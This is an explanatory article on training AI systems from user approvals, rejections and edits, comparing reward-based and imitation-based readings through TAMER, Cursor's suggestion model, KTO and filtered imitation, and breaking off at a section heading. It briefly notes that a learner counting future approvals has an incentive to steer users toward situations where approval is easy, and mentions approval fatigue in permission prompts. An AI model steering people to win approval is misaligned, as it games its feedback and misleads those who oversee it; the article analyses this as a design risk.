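# Learning from Human Approval, Rejection and Edits: Reinforcement or Imitation

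## What an approval, a rejection or an edit tells a learning system

In learning from human approval, an AI system drafts something or takes a step, a person accepts it, rejects it or makes a small edit, and a training procedure uses that response to adjust what the system proposes next time. Often this response is all the supervisor provides. Judging a proposal takes less time than producing the right answer, and it can take less skill. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the supervisor to a sports coach, who typically cannot perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful feedback.

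A client emails to ask when a report will be ready, and an assistant drafts the reply "You will have it by Thursday." The user can send the reply unchanged, delete it, or change "Thursday" to "Friday" before sending it. A programmer has the same options when a coding assistant proposes a change to a file. The software records what the user did but not why. A user who sent the Thursday reply may have thought it perfect or merely passable, or may not have read it. Anyone training the assistant on records of such actions has to decide what those actions mean.

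Software was learning from human approval and rejection before today's assistants existed. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a software agent that joined the conversation in an online text world, LambdaMOO, from May to October 2000 and learned from users who typed commands to reward or punish it. It received 3,171 rewards and punishments in five months. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, survey the next two decades, in which people trained robots and game-playing agents with buttons, speech and gestures. One landmark was TAMER (2009), a framework that learns to predict a trainer's reward. Commercial products now use the method too. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the code editor Cursor trains its suggestion model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day,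 on users' acceptances and rejections.

### The basic terms

A *situation* (usually called a "state" in the technical literature) is all the information the assistant has when it acts: the client's question, the earlier messages, perhaps the user's calendar. An *action* is what the assistant does in that situation, which in the example is to propose one complete draft or none. A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained model, by which the assistant chooses an action in each situation; π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses action a in situation s. *Approval feedback* is the user's acceptance or rejection of an action that the system proposed or took. An *edit* is the user's changed version of the proposal.

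A *reward* is a number attached to an action. A designer might set it at +1 for an accepted draft and −1 for a rejected one. *Reinforcement learning* makes actions more or less likely according to the reward they earn, and its aim is to make the following sum as large as possible on average:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. Suppose the programmer accepts a code change now (+1), and the change causes a failure three steps later (−2). With γ = 0 the change is worth 1, because only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 0.9 it is worth 1 − 0.729 × 2, or about −0.46, and the system learns to avoid it. Some designers who use human feedback choose γ = 0. Najar and Chetouani trace the practice to Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), who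 treated the trainer's response as a judgment of only the action just taken.

A *demonstration* is an example of the action a competent person would take. *Imitation learning* trains a system to match demonstrated actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the training procedure collects pairs of a situation s and a demonstrated action a*, and adjusts the policy π to maximise log π(a* | s) across those pairs. It uses no reward and no information about what happens after the action.

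### Evaluation and instruction

Textbooks on reinforcement learning distinguish evaluative feedback, which measures how good the learner's action was, from instructive feedback, which identifies the right action whatever the learner did. Suppose the email assistant has twenty stock replies and tries number 8. An evaluation might give that reply six points out of ten, while an instruction might identify number 13 as the right reply. The score is of little use until the assistant has tried other replies and seen their scores, so a learner has to search for the right action if it receives only evaluations, but not if it receives instructions.

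An approval evaluates only the draft on the screen, but because the user can only accept or reject, it can also identify the right action. If the user would accept exactly one of twenty possible replies, an acceptance identifies that reply as surely as an instruction would, while a rejection leaves nineteen possibilities open.

Edits are mixed in another way. A user who changes "Thursday" to "Friday" judges the draft wrong and also shows what would have been right, which is how Najar and Chetouani define corrective feedback. Unlike a pure instruction, though, an edit depends on the draft. If the assistant had proposed a warmer, longer reply with the correct day, the user would probably have sent that, and the training data would contain a different "right answer" to the same question.

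Specialists disagree on where to draw the line between reinforcement and imitation. In *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) note that some authors count evaluative feedback as a way of giving a demonstration, and on that ground they accept it as part of imitation learning, though they grant that it does not fit the term's literal meaning.

### How much one response is worth

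Information theory gives a rough measure of how weak this feedback is. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose there are ten candidate replies to the client, exactly one is right, and the assistant has no idea which. It lacks log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. A demonstration supplies all of them. So does an approval, because the approved reply must be the right one. A rejection only cuts the candidates from ten to nine, which is worth log₂(10/9) = 0.15 bits. If the assistant proposes a reply at random, it has one chance in ten of an approval, so a judgement yields on average

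0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 bits,

about a seventh of a demonstration. An assistant that never repeats a rejected reply would need 5.4 judgements on average to find the right one.

The gap in information between a demonstration and a judgement widens with the number of candidates. With a thousand candidates, a demonstration carries 9.97 bits and a judgement of a random candidate carries 0.01. Judgements are more informative in practice because a trained assistant does not propose drafts at random. If its drafts are right with probability p, a judgement carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average, with a maximum of one bit at p = 0.5. Approval feedback is therefore a poor way to teach a system from scratch, but a much better way to improve one that already succeeds fairly often.

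Feedback that carries few bits can still be valuable. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay on language models, notes that reinforcement learning with a single pass-or-fail verdict per long output can bring strong gains in as few as ten training steps. It attributes this to the fact that the verdict's few bits all concern success at the task. Word-by-word imitation receives far more bits, but most concern wording that doesn't affect success. For example, an assistant that copies the user's own email learns the correct day along with the greeting, the punctuation and the sign-off. The essay labels this explanation speculative and explicitly assumes a reward that captures exactly what the designer wants. A good software test may come close to such a reward, but it is much less clear whether a click on "send" does.

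A bigger weakness of the calculation is that it assumes one right answer, when most emails have several acceptable replies. Suppose that five of the ten candidates are acceptable, one of those five is the best, and the user approves any of the five. Approval then raises the probability that a reply is the best one from 1/10 to 1/5. The table shows how much information each user response carries about which reply is best.

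| Response | One right reply | Five acceptable replies, one best |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of the best reply | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Approval | 3.32 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Rejection | 0.15 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Judgement of a random candidate, on average | 0.47 bits | 0.11 bits |

In this case, an approval now provides almost no information about the best reply, less than a rejection does. A demonstration provides 3.32 bits only if the user writes the best reply. If the user writes any adequate reply, it provides 0.06 bits, the same as an approval. However, if the designer only wants to know whether this particular reply is adequate, an approval fully answers the question.

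A learner that takes acceptance to mean a reply was right, when it may only have been good enough, can fail even with unlimited feedback. Suppose that an assistant has two stock replies and that users accept reply A 80% of the time and reply B 90% of the time. The assistant counts each acceptance as a vote for the reply it showed and each rejection as a vote for the other one. It always shows the reply with more votes and picks at random when they tie. Whichever reply gets ahead collects most of the new votes, so an early lead tends to last. The chance that the assistant settles on B is only 59%. With acceptance rates of 10% and 20% it never settles, because most responses are rejections and each rejection counts as a vote for the other reply. The assistant can avoid both problems by treating the responses as evaluations, trying both replies many times and comparing their acceptance rates.

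The users discussed so far have all at least read the draft. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. To a learner that knows only this overall rate, an approval carries 0.04 bits of information and a rejection about 5. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic points out, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If a user has stopped reading the requests, their approval contains no information about the action.

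Users often give no feedback at all. In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received roughly one reward or punishment for every twenty. Its average reward fell over that time, even though it had learned the preferences of the users who showed clear ones. Isbell and colleagues attribute the fall to users growing bored or changing their minds, and to satisfied users tending to stop giving feedback. A designer who counted missing feedback from satisfied users as mild disapproval would penalise the system for actions they liked.

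### Three readings of the same click

A designer can interpret an approval in three ways. It can be a reward, which the system should earn as much of as possible. It can be an indirect demonstration, because the user who accepts a draft certifies it as something a competent person would have written, and the system should copy it. Or it can be a comment on the system's current behavior, from which the system should infer what the user wants.

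Cursor's suggestion model shows the reward reading at work. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. The numbers thus encode a decision about how much annoyance a useful suggestion is worth. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly moved (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer suggestions that users would have rejected, which is a real benefit to a programmer but no sign that the accepted code got better.

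The choice of reading affects the whole design. A rejection treated as a reward makes the Thursday draft less likely in future. Plain imitation can't use the rejection, because a rejected draft gives the system nothing to copy. A rejection treated as a comment may mean only that the draft fell below the standard the user now expects, and the same draft might have earned praise a month earlier. Old feedback then becomes outdated as the system improves, so the designer has to keep collecting *on-policy data*, meaning feedback on actions from the version of the policy now in training. The discount factor also matters, because a system that counts future approvals has an incentive to steer towards situations where approval is easy to get. The Friday edit could be used as a demonstration, as a low reward for the Thursday draft, or as a *preference pair*, meaning two outputs for the same request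 with one marked as better.

An algorithm can fail to learn if it assumes the wrong kind of feedback. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) compares algorithms that treat human feedback as a label for the right action, as a reward, or as a judgement relative to the learner's current policy. Each has its own objective and rule for updating the policy. The paper cites experiments with simulated trainers by MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in which convergence depended critically on whether the feedback was the kind the algorithm assumed. Real trainers are harder to match to an algorithm, because the kind of feedback people give may vary with the person and the task, and changes with their instructions.

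## The case for treating approval as reward

Supporters of treating approval as reward start from the point that people can sometimes judge a task they cannot demonstrate. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that some robots have more moving parts than any simple set of controls can handle. Nobody can demonstrate a task on such a robot, but an observer can still judge how well it did.

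If approval is a reward, that observer can teach. Rejections become useful too, because the learner can make a rejected action less likely. The supervisor's own skill no longer limits the learner, because the learner tries its own actions and keeps those that earn the most approval. These may include some the supervisor would never have thought of.

### TAMER

Knox and Stone built a training procedure on this view and called it TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. The procedure repeats three steps.

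The learner must first work out which action the trainer meant. People take time to react, so a key press usually concerns something that happened a moment earlier. TAMER divides the credit among recent actions according to the probability that the trainer was responding to each. In one test task, Mountain Car, a simulated underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that all reaction times between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a key press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier, too recently for the trainer to have reacted. The action before it overlaps 0.1 seconds of the 0.4-second reaction window, so it gets 25% of the credit. The two before that get 37.5% each.

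The second step fits a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how much the trainer will reward action a in situation s. In the original version, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features of the situation and the action. If the model predicted 0.2 for the credited actions and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8, and the procedure shifts the weights in proportion to that error. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights don't change. A silent trainer may have looked away or stopped because the agent already performs well.

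In the third step the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward, with no random exploration. When the trainer keeps punishing a bad action, its predicted reward eventually drops below that of another action, which the agent then tries. Knox and Stone acknowledge that this isn't enough if there are good actions the trainer doesn't know about.

TAMER is a *myopic learner*, which chooses each action for its immediate feedback alone (a discount factor of 0). The reasoning is that the trainer has already considered later consequences. For example, a trainer may reward the car for backing away from the goal because it needs the run-up. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) later showed that counting future approval as well can backfire, because learners can be drawn to positive reward cycles, which are loops of actions that bring more reward than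 punishment.

In the TAMER experiments, nine people trained agents to play the puzzle game Tetris and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of each group could not program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers had their agents clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. The fastest-starting automatic method cleared 5 lines at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Slower methods did far better in the end, though. A genetic algorithm that optimised its play directly reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. The results are good evidence that untrained people can teach quickly by judging alone, but poor evidence that an agent will become better than its teacher, since progress stopped when the trainers had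 no more corrections to give.

### Feedback against demonstration

In a 2011 pilot study, *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone compared the two kinds of teaching. They recruited 16 undergraduates from a first-semester computer science course. Each student taught agents two tasks, first balancing a pole on a moving cart and then Mountain Car, and taught each task both by TAMER-style feedback and by demonstration, in random order and after a practice session. To demonstrate, students controlled the cart or car from the keyboard. Both kinds of learner used the same simple method, generalising from the most similar recorded situations. After every teaching episode, the researchers froze the learned policy and ran it 1,000 times. Three students didn't finish Mountain Car, leaving 13 for that task.

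Demonstration outperformed feedback on both tasks, during teaching and in the frozen policies. But the sample was small, the researchers ran no significance tests, and the coin tosses that set the order of methods produced an uneven split: 14 of 16 students taught the pole task by feedback first, as did 9 of 13 in Mountain Car. Among students who used a method second, feedback and demonstration performed almost equally well. Feedback also improved after the researchers began telling students to give it often, although, oddly, so did demonstration. Knox and colleagues concluded that feedback needs more preparation, because driving a car with keyboard keys is like playing a video game, whereas few people have trained anything with a reward button.

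The tasks also favoured demonstration, because students could perform them. The argument for reward is strongest for tasks that people can't perform, and the study included none. One result does fit the claim about ceilings. Policies learned from demonstration at best matched the demonstrations, and did much worse in Mountain Car, while policies learned from feedback did at least as well as the agent had during teaching.

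### Policy gradients and the choice to show nothing

TAMER predicts rewards and picks the action with the best prediction. Many later systems adjust the policy directly, with a *policy gradient*. In the textbook Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the core of the method as a rule for changing the policy's parameters θ after it takes action a in situation s. With the reward r as the score, the rule is:

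change in θ ∝ r × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. Each step moves them in this direction in proportion to the reward, so a negative reward moves them the opposite way. Over many sampled actions, these steps raise the average reward.

Cursor trains its code-completion model this way. In the simplified version described earlier, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is 40%, a suggestion earns 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = +0.15 on average, so the model should show it. At 10%, it earns 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.15, so the model should show nothing. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

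A model trained only to copy accepted suggestions would never learn to stay silent. Users can't accept a suggestion they haven't seen, so the accepted examples contain no silence to copy. The policy gradient makes the difference exact. Suppose the model shows a suggestion with probability q, set by a single parameter (the log-odds of showing). Under Cursor's rewards, the average push on that parameter is q(1 − q)(p − 0.25), where p is the chance of acceptance. Copying accepted suggestions amounts to a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for everything else, which gives q(1 − q)p. That is positive whenever users accept at all. With q = 0.5 the pushes are:

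| Chance of acceptance | Cursor's rewards | Copying accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.0375 | +0.1000 |
| 10% | −0.0375 | +0.0250 |

A designer could patch the imitation method by treating every rejected suggestion as a demonstration of showing nothing. The model would then learn to show suggestions as often as users accept them. Where users accept 40% of the time, it would show a suggestion 40% of the time and earn an average reward of 0.06 per request. A reward maximiser would always show a suggestion in those cases and earn an average of 0.15.

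Another option is to leave the model unchanged and hide its weaker suggestions. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, which found that a small separate model used 11 features to score suggestions and blocked any that scored below 15%. They chose the policy gradient because it changes what the model produces.

That choice creates a constant need for new data. The policy gradient formula holds only for actions sampled from the current policy, so each update makes the previous data out of date. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version to users and collect their responses for the next training step. It receives more than 400 million requests a day, so if they are evenly spread, at least 25 to 33 million arrive in that time. An assistant with a few thousand users would need far longer to collect the same amount of data.

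### What a rejection teaches

A system can learn to stay silent only if rejections count in its training. Rejections can also improve what it produces. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment that trained two language models on mathematics problems by penalising wrong answers and ignoring right ones. Both models improved, often by as much as with standard reinforcement learning on all the answers. Rewarding only the right answers raised the success rate on a single attempt but made the answers less varied, which lowered the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

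Rejecting an answer shifts its probability to the others. Suppose the email assistant gives "Thursday" a probability of 50%, "Friday" 40% and everything else 10%. If a rejection eliminates "Thursday" and the rest keep their proportions, "Friday" rises to 80%. The rejection doesn't show which answer is right, but the assistant's existing knowledge already favors "Friday" among those that remain. If "Friday" had started at 1%, the same rejection would have raised it only to 2%, and most of the probability would have gone to other wrong answers.

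Later experiments fit this account. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that training on failures alone works when a model is already strong at the task, while training on successes alone does better on logic tasks where the model is weak. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports the largest gains from wrong answers that are well reasoned apart from a subtle error, and finds that careless use of wrong answers often makes a model worse. But the evidence that failures alone are enough is mixed. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on successes alone or failures alone damaged the model's reasoning, increasingly so as training went on. In this kind of training, an automatic checker grades the answers and makes fewer mistakes than a hurried user.

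*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that rejections inherently carry more information than approvals, because a rejection decisively rules out a region of possible responses, while an approval only weakly points to one good response among infinitely many. The earlier calculation in bits showed that this can be true when many replies are acceptable, but not when only one is. Moreover, a rejection rules out a whole region only if the learner can tell which feature of the draft was at fault, and deleting a draft doesn't reveal that.

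### Training a language model on unpaired labels

By 2023 a popular way to train language models on human judgements was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs preference pairs. Users who send or delete a draft don't produce pairs, because they see only one draft per request. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of good or bad on each output. It is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

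For a request x and an output y, KTO first computes how much more likely the new policy makes that output than the starting policy did:

r = log [π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)]

If training has raised the Friday reply from 1% to 2%, r is log 2, or 0.69. KTO then compares r with a reference point z₀, which is the average of the same quantity over outputs that the new policy itself would produce. This average, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its start. The value of an example is

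- for a good output, λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀));
- for a bad output, λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)).

The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, β sets how quickly it levels off, and the weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") examples count. Training maximizes the average value, which pushes good outputs above the reference point and bad ones below it. The reference point works much like a *KL penalty*, which grows as the new policy moves away from the starting one. If training raises a good output only by crudely shifting the whole policy, the reference point z₀ rises too and the gain disappears.

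Because σ is nearly flat at both ends, KTO largely ignores labels that clash strongly with the current policy. With β = 0.1, an example whose r is 50 below the reference point has about 1/38 the influence of an example at that point. This protects the model against mistaken clicks, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that it may also discard correct labels that are hard to learn.

The researchers tested KTO mostly on data made for DPO, splitting each pair into one good and one bad example. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test they kept only one output per request, which removed the pairing and 72% of the data. An AI judge preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, and each figure had a margin of error of nearly 4 points. An even simpler method supports treating approval as reward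 more directly. The researchers ran a policy-gradient algorithm on stored data with a reward of +1 for every good output and −1 for every bad one, and it performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest.

The same experiments offer modest support for the idea that a learner can surpass its examples. The 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models trained on judgements produced answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the reference answers, many of which people had written. The support is modest because the judge was itself a language model.

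Later work has revised KTO. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) dropped KTO's basis in psychology and trained the model as a classifier that separates good outputs from bad, using r (scaled by β) as its score. They proved that this classifier's loss is always larger than the DPO loss on the corresponding pairs, so reducing it also limits the DPO loss. Their reference point is the midpoint between the average scores of good and bad outputs. On a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement, and the classifier did much better with the new reference point than with none.

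Jung and colleagues also addressed a problem that is hard to see in split pairs. If an assistant writes well and codes badly, most approvals will be for writing and most rejections for code. Their method gives more weight to rejections on the kinds of request that usually earn approval, so that the model learns to distinguish good answers from bad ones rather than writing from coding.

A larger weakness of KTO is that it usually learns from stored feedback. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) compared stored data with on-policy data for three training methods, including KTO and DPO. Models trained on-policy had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those trained on stored data. The gap disappeared when the researchers regularly updated the starting policy and limited how much any single word could affect training, as long as the model was already fairly likely to produce the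 stored outputs. This is a substantial improvement for a company that can't release a new model every two hours.

KTO remains in use. *ToolRec* (2026) uses a weighted version of KTO to train an on-device assistant's suggested queries on users' clicks, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends KTO to code, using feedback from running the program. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, build on the classifier method instead. They treat a user's own past writing as good examples and other people's as bad ones, and correct for what everybody's writing has in common.

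Meta's method is closer to TAMER's. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether users of the company's chatbot will react to a response with "Love". Users give this reaction to about 0.1% of messages. Meta then used reinforcement learning to optimise responses for that prediction, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

### Who chooses the numbers

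Critics can object that users never assigned 0.75 to an acceptance or −0.25 to a rejection. They pressed a key or kept typing, and the designer chose the numbers. If an accepted suggestion gets a reward of A and a rejected one gets −B, showing a suggestion has positive expected reward when its chance of acceptance is above B/(A + B). Swapping the sizes of Cursor's two numbers would raise that threshold from 25% to 75%, so the same user behavior would produce a very different product.

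KTO's weights have the same effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good examples slightly more total weight than bad ones for most tasks, and the reverse where avoiding harm matters more, such as preventing toxic output. In one of their tests, halving the weight on good examples cut a model's score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 52.6 to 30.5. *ToolRec* handles the uncertainty by computing two weights, one based on the user's behaviour and one on the suggestion's usefulness to the system. Each click gets the larger weight and each non-click the smaller, so the penalty for a non-click is heavy only when both weights are large.

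Designers can try to measure reward values instead of choosing them. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, based their rewards on the time a suggestion saves or wastes. Their default estimates of reading, typing and eye-movement times imply that a four-letter completion is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is above about 11%. When they timed nine people typing, a wrong suggestion took up only about 50 milliseconds and a right one 10, so the threshold that maximizes speed should be close to zero. But they also cite earlier research in which people often liked suggestions that slowed them down, so time isn't all that users care about.

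Defenders of the reward reading can reasonably reply that every method makes this choice somewhere. Doubling all three of Cursor's numbers, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best policy unchanged, so the designer is choosing a single threshold, and can state it openly and test it on users. Copying accepted suggestions also sets a threshold, but at zero, which few users would pick. Still, this doesn't establish the right threshold for a particular person. Two programmers may accept exactly the same suggestions, and so produce identical clicks, even though one hardly notices the rejected ones and the other loses her train of thought each time.

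## The case for treating approved actions as demonstrations

A designer who doesn't want to assign a numerical reward to each click can treat an approved draft as a demonstration, taking the approval to mean "this is what should be done here". Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues argued for this reading in *Policy Shaping* (2013), where they treated feedback as a label on whether an action was optimal. They objected that earlier researchers had converted "that's right" and "that's wrong" into rewards by hand, with different numbers for each task.

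Copying approved actions is also stable. Training raises log π(a | s) for each approved draft, and this can never exceed 0, because a probability can't exceed 1. Giving a stored rejected draft a reward of −1 instead adds −log π(a | s) to the objective, which grows without limit as the draft's probability approaches 0. Cutting that probability from 1% to 0.01% improves the objective by log 100, or about 4.6, and cutting it again to 0.0001% improves the objective by the same amount, although no user would notice the second cut. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that such examples can ruin a model, and notes that removing them gives the objective an upper limit. On-policy training is less exposed to this problem, because a model that has stopped producing a draft gets no more rejections of it.

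### Filtered imitation

The basic procedure is *filtered imitation*, which most papers call rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, set out a version called RAFT, in which a program that checks mathematics answers does the approving. With a person in that role, the steps are:

1. The current policy produces one or more drafts for each request.
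2. The person approves some drafts, and the designer discards the rest.
3. Training raises log π(a | s) on the approved drafts, exactly as it would for drafts a person had written.
4. The new policy produces the next batch of drafts, and the cycle repeats.

If training fits the approved drafts perfectly, each round multiplies a draft's probability by its acceptance rate, then rescales the probabilities to total 100%. Suppose the assistant starts by using the two stock replies from earlier equally often, and A has an acceptance rate of 80% and B 90%. B's share rises to 53% after one round, 76% after ten and 91% after twenty. This assistant keeps trying both replies, whereas the vote-counting assistant described earlier often got stuck on A because it showed only the leading reply.

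Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, prove a general result of this kind. In a task of fixed length that ends in success or failure, repeated filtering on success converges to an optimal policy, provided the starting policy gives every action some chance. The proof works with exact probabilities, and real samples are limited. A draft with a 1% chance has a 53% chance of not appearing at all in 64 samples, and training then makes it even rarer. (A later section covers when this procedure is equivalent to reinforcement learning.)

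### Where developers use it

Lambert calls the method one of the most widely used and least documented in its field, and cites Meta's Llama 2 chat models as an example of its use. *CoTrace* (2026) traces the dominant way of training AI agents back to this method. In *ActICL* (2026), for example, each model attempts tasks that require tools and is then trained on about 4,000 of its own fully correct runs.

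Many developers combine filtered imitation with reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for physical-world tasks, uses it between two stages of reinforcement learning, with about a million examples. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), on a recommendation model, uses it to preserve rare correct answers that the model tends to forget during reinforcement learning. *Marathoner* (2026) uses a related method that is closer to ordinary demonstration, training a smaller model to copy 40,820 successful runs by a stronger model, Kimi K3.

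In most of this work a program decides what to keep, but *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on feedback from people. A crowd worker described several abstract shapes out of ten, and a model had to select the right ones over a series of turns. A language model read each follow-up message and judged whether the worker approved of the last selection ("good") or not ("try again"), so workers never pressed an approval button.

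The researchers compared filtered imitation with a policy gradient and with KTO, the method for unpaired labels described earlier. Each version played about 330 games per round, then trained on the results. After three rounds, filtered imitation was ahead, the policy gradient came second, and the model trained with KTO had begun to produce invalid commands. Over six rounds, the best version raised its success rate from 31% to 82%. The original model, redeployed at the end, succeeded only 33% of the time, so the improvement did not come simply from workers learning to give better instructions.

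Chen and colleagues suggest that rejections helped little because the model had so many possible actions. The comparison favours imitation when there is little data, but it doesn't show which method would do better with more of it. The researchers had little room to tune KTO during a live test, and the starting model had already learned from 25 games between people.

### Policy shaping

Filtered imitation takes every approval at face value. Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, allows for mistakes. It assumes that each response is correct with probability C, the feedback's reliability. If a move is right, the trainer approves it with probability C. If it is wrong, the trainer approves it with probability 1 − C. With C = 0.8, an approval is four times as likely for a right move as for a wrong one, so it multiplies the odds that the move is right by four. A rejection divides them by four.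 If d is the number of approvals minus the number of rejections, and the odds start out even, the probability that the move is right is

C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d).

For C = 0.8 and d = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The table shows how strongly the result depends on reliability.

| Approvals minus rejections | C = 0.55 | C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
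| 2 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.999 |

In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues added the assumption that each situation has only one right move. Each move then gets a weight of (C/(1 − C))^d, and its probability is its share of the total weight. The agent also learns a set of probabilities from the game's score, and the algorithm multiplies the two sets and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the agent's experience gives move A a probability of 30% and move B 70%, while feedback gives A 94% and B 6%. The combined policy chooses A 87% of the time.

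The researchers tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher whose reliability they could control. They compared it with three methods that convert feedback into numerical rewards. One adds the reward to the game's score, another uses it to bias the choice of moves, and the third sometimes hands control to the move with the best feedback. On a scale where 0 matches an agent without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible, perfect feedback on every move gave these results:

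| Method | Pac-Man | Frogger |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Biasing the choice of moves | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Adding feedback to the game's score | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Handing over control | 0.34 | 0.07 |

Advise did best in six of the eight tests. In Pac-Man, when only 55% of the feedback was correct, Advise did about as well as the agent without feedback, while the other three methods did much worse. When half the moves received feedback and 80% of it was correct, biasing the choice of moves beat Advise in Pac-Man, by 0.25 to 0.13, but lost to it in Frogger.

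However, the tests suited Advise. The simulated teacher made exactly the kind of random mistakes that the formula assumes, and the researchers gave Advise the teacher's true reliability. They tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings when the feedback got worse. They also altered the games' scores wherever two moves were equally good, so that only one was best. Zhang and colleagues report that a later study validated the approach with human trainers.

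Advise still needs the designer to set C, but the designer can measure it by asking users to judge drafts whose quality is already known. A single value of C may be too simple, though. A hurried user might approve 98% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones. An approval from this user multiplies the odds that an action is right by only 1.09, while a rejection divides them by five. With C set at 0.8, the formula would count each approval as strong evidence.

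### When an approved action is only acceptable

An assistant that copies every approved email will copy the passable ones too. Repeating the process favors the better reply if users accept it more often, as with replies A and B. But if users always accept both a passable reply and an excellent one, filtered imitation never changes their proportions. A reward of +1 for each acceptance can't separate them either, so the problem here is yes-or-no feedback rather than imitation.

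Advise has its own problem here because it treats every disagreement between users as error. If 60 of 100 users accept a reply, d is 20, and with C = 0.8 the formula gives a probability of almost 1 that the reply is right. The version that assumes one right action can also favor a reply with a lower acceptance rate. A reply accepted in 60% of 1,000 showings has a d of 200 and easily beats one accepted in 90% of 100 showings, which has a d of only 80.

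The best practical answer is to rank the approved actions before copying them. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains an agent to write weather reports, keeps at most two correct runs per question and prefers those with fewer errors, fewer turns and shorter answers. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* favours questions on which the model's retained attempts agree, because a single correct answer may be a lucky guess. These methods work by adding a standard that the approval didn't contain. The designer is again deciding what counts as better, which the imitation reading was supposed to leave to the user. (How to learn from "good enough" actions comes up again in the section on edits.)

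### What happens to the rejections

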